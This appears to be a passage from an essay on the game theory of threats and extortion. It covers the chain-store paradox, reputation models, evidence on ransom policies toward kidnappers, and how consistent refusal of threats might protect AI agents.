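Finally, Alice may harm Bob to influence other people who are watching. The foreword to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes Felix Batista, who had helped negotiate many ransoms in Mexico. Kidnappers seized him just after he had given businessmen a seminar on avoiding abduction, and presumably murdered him. People took his disappearance as a warning from the kidnapping rings not to resist.

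| Alice's reason | Would she do it if nobody else found out? | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| She can take Bob's money | Yes | Making the money harder to take |
| He is in her way | Yes | Letting her pay him to move |
| She thinks he will pay | Yes | Better evidence of his policy |
| She wants to frighten others | No | Others who ignore what happens to him |

The last reason exposes a gap in the weak definition of strategic absence, which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. Bob meets this definition even though she harms him, because she gains only by changing what other people do. He doesn't meet the strong definition, because she couldn't make an example of him if he didn't exist.

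### Agents that cooperate with everyone

A rock that always cooperates, or *cooperate-rock*, attracts people who want it to stay as it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as before, Alice gets 2 if she and the rock both cooperate and 3 if she defects.

Agents that follow logical decision theory also defect against the cooperate-rock. They can cooperate with each other in this game, but they cooperate only when the other side's choice depends on theirs, and the rock cooperates whatever they do.

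This can change if other agents care how Alice treats the rock. Suppose some of the agents she meets are cooperate-rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and a rock. If she cooperates with the rocks, she gets 2 every time. If she exploits them, she gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everyone else. When a tenth of the agents are rocks, exploiting them gets her only 1.2 on average, so she cooperates with them. She exploits them once they make up more than half of the agents.

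Whether Alice gains by exploiting rocks depends on how much is at stake in each meeting, as well as how many agents are on each side. If the stakes with rocks are 100 times larger, she gains by exploiting them even when they are only a tenth of the agents she meets. The rocks' protectors also lose something, because each gets 1 instead of 2 when it refuses to cooperate with an Alice who would have cooperated with it, so a designer shouldn't count on finding many protectors.

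A modest ability to respond would protect Bob better. Suppose he tries to predict whether Alice will cooperate, is right with probability *a*, and does whatever he expects her to do. She gets 2*a* on average by cooperating and 3 − 2*a* by defecting, so she cooperates if *a* is above 75%.

Bob's prediction has to depend on what this particular Alice will do. The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker gets paid because he can tell which travellers will keep their word. If he couldn't tell, but picked up everyone because half of all travellers pay, he might still cover his costs. But a traveller who intended to cheat him would get the same lift, so nobody would have a selfish reason to pay. Agents who plan to cheat also have a reason to look trustworthy, so Bob's predictions have to be right three-quarters of the time about agents that are trying to fool him.

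### Punishing some targets to keep others paying

An agent that always defects or refuses avoids this exploitation, but others may punish it to make an example of it. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky's argument from the rock. Attacking a rock shows other victims that they would gain nothing by becoming unresponsive too.

Yudkowsky had made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. In the reply, the author suggests that an ordinary threatener might do this for profit rather than out of spite. The author adds that the game has become Hawk–Dove (also called Chicken), and that the threatener is also a rock, one that always plays the aggressive move. The target can either yield or be equally stubborn, which destroys them both.

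Whether such punishment is worthwhile depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying it out. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the threatener loses 101 by attacking a rock that always defects and gains an extra 2 from each victim who keeps surrendering, so it would have to keep at least 51 victims surrendering for every rock it attacked.

Alice's button makes punishment much cheaper. Suppose she has 100 targets, each with $10,000. Of these, 80 pay $1,000 when threatened and 20 never pay, and she knows which are which. If she presses the button on all 20 refusers, she ends up with

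80 × $1,000 − 20 × $500 = $70,000.

If she doesn't punish the 20 who refuse, she gets $80,000. But some of the payers may notice that refusing costs nothing and start to refuse too. If more than 10 do, she ends up with less than the $70,000 she would have after punishing all 20. Punishing them is therefore worthwhile if it stops more than 10 payers from refusing. More generally, if *R* targets refuse, punishing each costs *c* and each payer brings in *g*, punishment is worthwhile if it stops more than *Rc*/*g* payers from refusing.

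Punishing a few refusers at random is a much stronger strategy for Alice than punishing all of them. Paying costs a target $1,000 and being punished costs $10,000, so a target has no reason to stop paying if refusers face more than a 10% chance of punishment. If Alice picked three of the 20 refusers at random, each would face a 15% chance and lose $1,500 on average, which is more than they would have lost by paying. This would cost her $1,500, so it would be worthwhile if it kept two payers from switching.

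Alice also has more reason to punish some refusers than others. She loses nothing by sparing a boulder, because no other agent can become one. But if she spares an AI whose developer chose to make it refuse, other developers can copy the design. They are more likely to copy an AI that refuses threats and accepts offers than one that ignores everybody, because ignoring everybody gives up the gains from trade. Alice may therefore gain more by making an example of an AI built to respond selectively than of one that never responds.

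### The chain-store paradox

One difficulty with this strategy is that Alice has to be willing to punish refusers when the time comes. Selten raised this problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, published as a journal article in 1978) with a story about a chain store that faces one possible competitor in each of several towns. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store either shares that market or starts a price war that hurts both sides.

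Alice's situation has the same structure if she deals with her targets one at a time. A target who refuses is like a competitor who enters, and pressing the button is like starting a price war.

| | Target | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Target refuses and Alice lets it go | $0 | $0 |
| Target refuses and Alice punishes it | −$10,000 | −$500 |

Suppose she hasn't bound herself to press the button, and everyone knows these payoffs. When she reaches the hundredth target, nobody is left to learn from her example, so she won't spend $500 to punish a refusal. The hundredth target knows this and refuses. Since the hundredth will refuse whatever happens, she gains nothing by punishing the ninety-ninth, who therefore also refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, so all 100 refuse and she punishes none of them.

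Selten called this a paradox because most people would expect the store to fight early competitors to deter later ones. He thought explaining such behaviour would require a theory of people with limited rationality.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that even a small doubt about a store's motives gives it a reason to fight early competitors at a loss. In their model the store may be "weak", so that price wars cost it money, or "strong", so that it benefits from them. Competitors can't tell which it is, but they can see how it has treated others. If a weak store shared even one market, they would learn that it is weak.

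Their result gives a simple rule for the targets. Let *b* be the cost of paying divided by the cost of being punished, which in Alice's case is $1,000/$10,000 = 0.1. Let *p* be the probability that she enjoys punishing people, and let *n* be the number of targets who have yet to decide. The next target pays if

*p* > *b*ⁿ.

Suppose *b* is 10% and the targets start by thinking there is a 0.5% chance that Alice enjoys punishing. When three targets are left, the next one pays because *b*³ is 0.1%, which is below 0.5%. When two are left, the next one refuses because *b*² is 1%, which is above it. The first 98 of 100 targets therefore pay. Even an Alice who dislikes punishing would certainly punish any of the first 97 if they refused, because she would otherwise lose the income from later targets. Kreps and Wilson give an example with a 10% doubt and *b* at one half, in which competitors stay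 out until only three are left.

Every competitor in that model responds to incentives, but *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) allows for some who would enter even if they were certain to face a price war. These competitors are the closest thing in its model to agents that never respond. The store still fights them if they enter early, because any other response would encourage more entry.

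Milgrom and Roberts assume that price wars always cost the store money, but that competitors suspect the store may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. A reputation for aggression is worth more the more competitors the store faces in turn and the more it values future profits. They suggest that price wars between the coffee brands Folger's and Maxwell House may have helped keep Folger's out of New York City, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a company is cutting prices to frighten future rivals.

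These models assume that everyone sees who has been punished and who hasn't. If Alice can punish people only in secret, the punishment teaches nobody anything. The result also depends on whether the store can bind itself in advance. If there is a small chance that it can, and competitors sometimes misread whether it has, then reputation no longer deters entry and Selten's result returns, even with the rest of the Kreps and Wilson model unchanged.

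Targets can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson describe a second model in which one competitor can enter repeatedly and the store is unsure of the competitor's motives. Both sides may then keep fighting, each hoping the other will give up first, even when both are almost certain at the outset to lose money in the short run. If Bob meets Alice many times, he could likewise accept some early losses to show that he never pays, while she accepts some to show that she always punishes. This resembles a commitment race, except that both sides build their commitments gradually.

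### When enough targets refuse

The main reply to the threat of punishment is that carrying it out costs money, and the cost rises as more targets refuse. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of 100 targets, punishing a refuser costs her $500, and everyone still paying would stop unless she punished all the refusers. With 20 refusers, she spends $10,000 to protect an income of $80,000. With 50, she spends $25,000 to protect $50,000. Once 67 refuse, she would have to spend $33,500 to protect $33,000, so she does better to stop punishing.

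That limit is less reassuring if she punishes only as often as she has to. If each refuser has just over a 10% chance of being punished, she spends about $50 per refuser on average. Her income from payers exceeds the cost of punishment until about 95 of the 100 refuse.

The targets would struggle to make punishing every refuser unprofitable. In the original example, 47 of the 80 payers would have to start refusing, and any one of them who did so alone would expect to lose $10,000 instead of $1,000. They would do better if they all refused together, but each would like the others to go first.

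Threateners have a similar problem. Suppose ten of them share the same targets, and each collects a tenth of the payments. If Alice punishes all 20 refusers herself, she bears the whole $10,000 cost but gets only $100 for each payer she keeps in line. Even if she kept all 80 payers in line, she would get only $8,000. Punishing three refusers would cost her $1,500, which would be worthwhile if it kept more than 15 payers in line, but she would rather one of the other nine did it.

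A more direct defence is for the remaining targets to ignore what happens to refusers. Alice punishes refusers only to influence onlookers, so the punishment is effectively a threat against the onlookers. If they would refuse regardless, she gains nothing by it. A policy of refusing threats should therefore cover threats made by hurting a third party. But this works only if Alice knows about the policy and adjusts to it, so it again matters who commits first. She does best if she has already committed to punishing refusers even when she can see that it won't influence anyone.

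### Evidence from kidnapping

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms have tested some of these ideas. The United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists since 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Sudan. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours after hearing this.

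Jenkins compares how often terrorists kidnapped people of different nationalities between 1970 and 2016, using a database from the University of Maryland.

| Nationality | People kidnapped | Government's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| American | 356 | Refuses to pay |
| British | 149 | Refuses to pay |
| French | 143 | Pays |
| German | 108 | Pays |

The countries that refuse kidnappers' demands have lost the most people, but this doesn't show that refusing makes things worse. There may be more Americans and Britons abroad in dangerous places, and their countries' foreign policies may make them more attractive targets. It is also hard to separate the effect of a policy from chance when kidnappers took an average of about eight Americans a year: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with data missing for 1993) and 48 in the 2000s.

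*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) examines whether successful negotiations led to more kidnappings. It uses a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimates when that rate changed. It compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly make concessions, including France, Germany and Italy.

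They estimate that kidnappers' successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range is 26% to 57%. They infer that the United States and Britain avoided a large increase by refusing kidnappers' demands, though their citizens remained at risk.

Countries that pay and countries that refuse differ less in this data than their reputations suggest. According to Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 23.8% of cases involving the ten conceding countries between 2001 and 2013, compared with 10.7% for Americans and 10.4% for Britons. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1%, partly because other governments made concessions to free American hostages and the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. The US government also lets families and companies pay. A kidnapper could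 therefore reasonably think that taking an American might bring a ransom or some other concession.

Other researchers found no sign that kidnappers target a particular nationality because its government pays ransoms. Jenkins describes a 2015 study by Loertscher and Milton for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, and a 2017 study by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman of the think tank New America, which covered 1,185 Western hostages. Both suggest that a government's ransom policy has little effect on who is kidnapped. Kidnappers often seize whoever is available, and may not know the victim's nationality until afterwards. Jenkins thinks more analysis is needed to reconcile this with the findings of Brandt and colleagues.

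The policy seems to matter more once kidnappers have a hostage. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 32% of their British ones, but only 12% of other Western hostages. Mellon and colleagues found that eight in ten hostages from the European Union went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons.

These figures suggest that refusing to pay may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose terrorists take 100 Americans and kill 47. If paying would have led to 87% more kidnappings, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, they would have taken 187. At the 12% death rate for other Westerners, they would have killed about 22. This comparison is biased against refusing, because jihadist groups are especially hostile to the United States and would probably have killed more than 12% of their American hostages even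 if it had paid. It also leaves out the people terrorists would have killed using the ransom money. Still, it shows why it matters whether threateners choose victims by how they will respond. If they don't, refusing doesn't prevent anyone from being targeted and may leave victims worse off.

Kidnappers can also gain from hostages in ways that refusal doesn't prevent, such as publicity or protection from bombing. Some make demands they expect a government to reject, so they can blame it for the hostages' deaths. Jenkins adds that they may kill some hostages to put more pressure on those who might pay for the others. These killings are the closest parallel to Alice punishing rocks, though Jenkins doesn't estimate how often they happen or how well they work.

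### What happened when others could pay

The evidence that rewards encourage kidnapping is somewhat stronger. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to free him. It later released 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Jenkins thinks the government's willingness to release prisoners invited more kidnappings and larger demands. Neighbouring Uruguay refused to release any, but kidnappings continued there, partly because the guerrillas wanted publicity.

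Argentina's government also refused to meet the guerrillas' demands, so they switched to kidnapping company executives. Companies paid, and the demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have shifted the threat to the companies. Similarly, if Alice can't influence an AI, she has a reason to threaten its owner.

By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, although their governments had different policies on concessions. The governments had suppressed the guerrilla groups, often with great brutality, and Jenkins considers this the most likely explanation.

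A government can try to prevent families from paying ransoms. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families, a measure that resembles the time lock on a bank vault. Jenkins notes that both Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. He warns that such laws may drive negotiations underground, and that prosecutors would find it hard to punish people for trying to save a relative. This fits Schelling's condition that the penalty for paying must be severe and certain. Even where kidnappings fall after a ban, the ban's effect is hard to separate from that of better policing.

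Bans on paying ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, rest on the same reasoning. But if the attacker breaks into many systems before finding out who owns them, a victim who can't pay has already lost the files. The ban then helps mainly by reducing what the attacker expects to earn from future victims.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI agents

Kidnapping data could understate or overstate how well consistent refusal would work for an AI agent. Governments rarely convince kidnappers that nobody will pay, because families, companies and other governments may step in. A developer might be able to show that an AI has no access to money and that no employee can override it, in which case the data may understate how well refusal would work.

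Someone who threatens an AI may know exactly which system it is before deciding whether to attack, whereas kidnappers who seize people at a checkpoint have much less choice of victim. A reputation for refusing should therefore protect an AI more than a passport from a country that refuses to pay ransoms protects a traveller. This holds only if the threatener can tell which systems refuse and which give in.

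Many copies of an AI may also share one policy. If a single developer controls all 100 of Alice's targets, it can make them all refuse at once, which leaves her no payers to frighten. Families of hostages can't coordinate like this. But if many developers each control a few systems, they face the same difficulty as the 80 payers.

Cheap attacks would help the threatener. If software let Alice destroy a target's money for $5 instead of $500, punishing all 20 refusers would cost her $100, and she would profit if this stopped even one payer from refusing. Punishing every refuser would stay profitable unless more than 99% of her targets refused. The kidnapping studies can't show what happens when punishing a refuser costs almost nothing, because a kidnapper has to capture, hide and guard each hostage.

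The finding most likely to carry over is that punishing the threatener can deter threats even when targets pay. Jenkins points out that families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary kidnappers, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch those responsible. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Punishment may therefore work less well against people who accept death for a cause, but it should work better against an Alice who only wants money. If she faced a 10% chance of a $20,000 fine for each threat, she would lose $2,000 on average to gain at most $1,000, so she would have no reason to threaten even targets who always pay.
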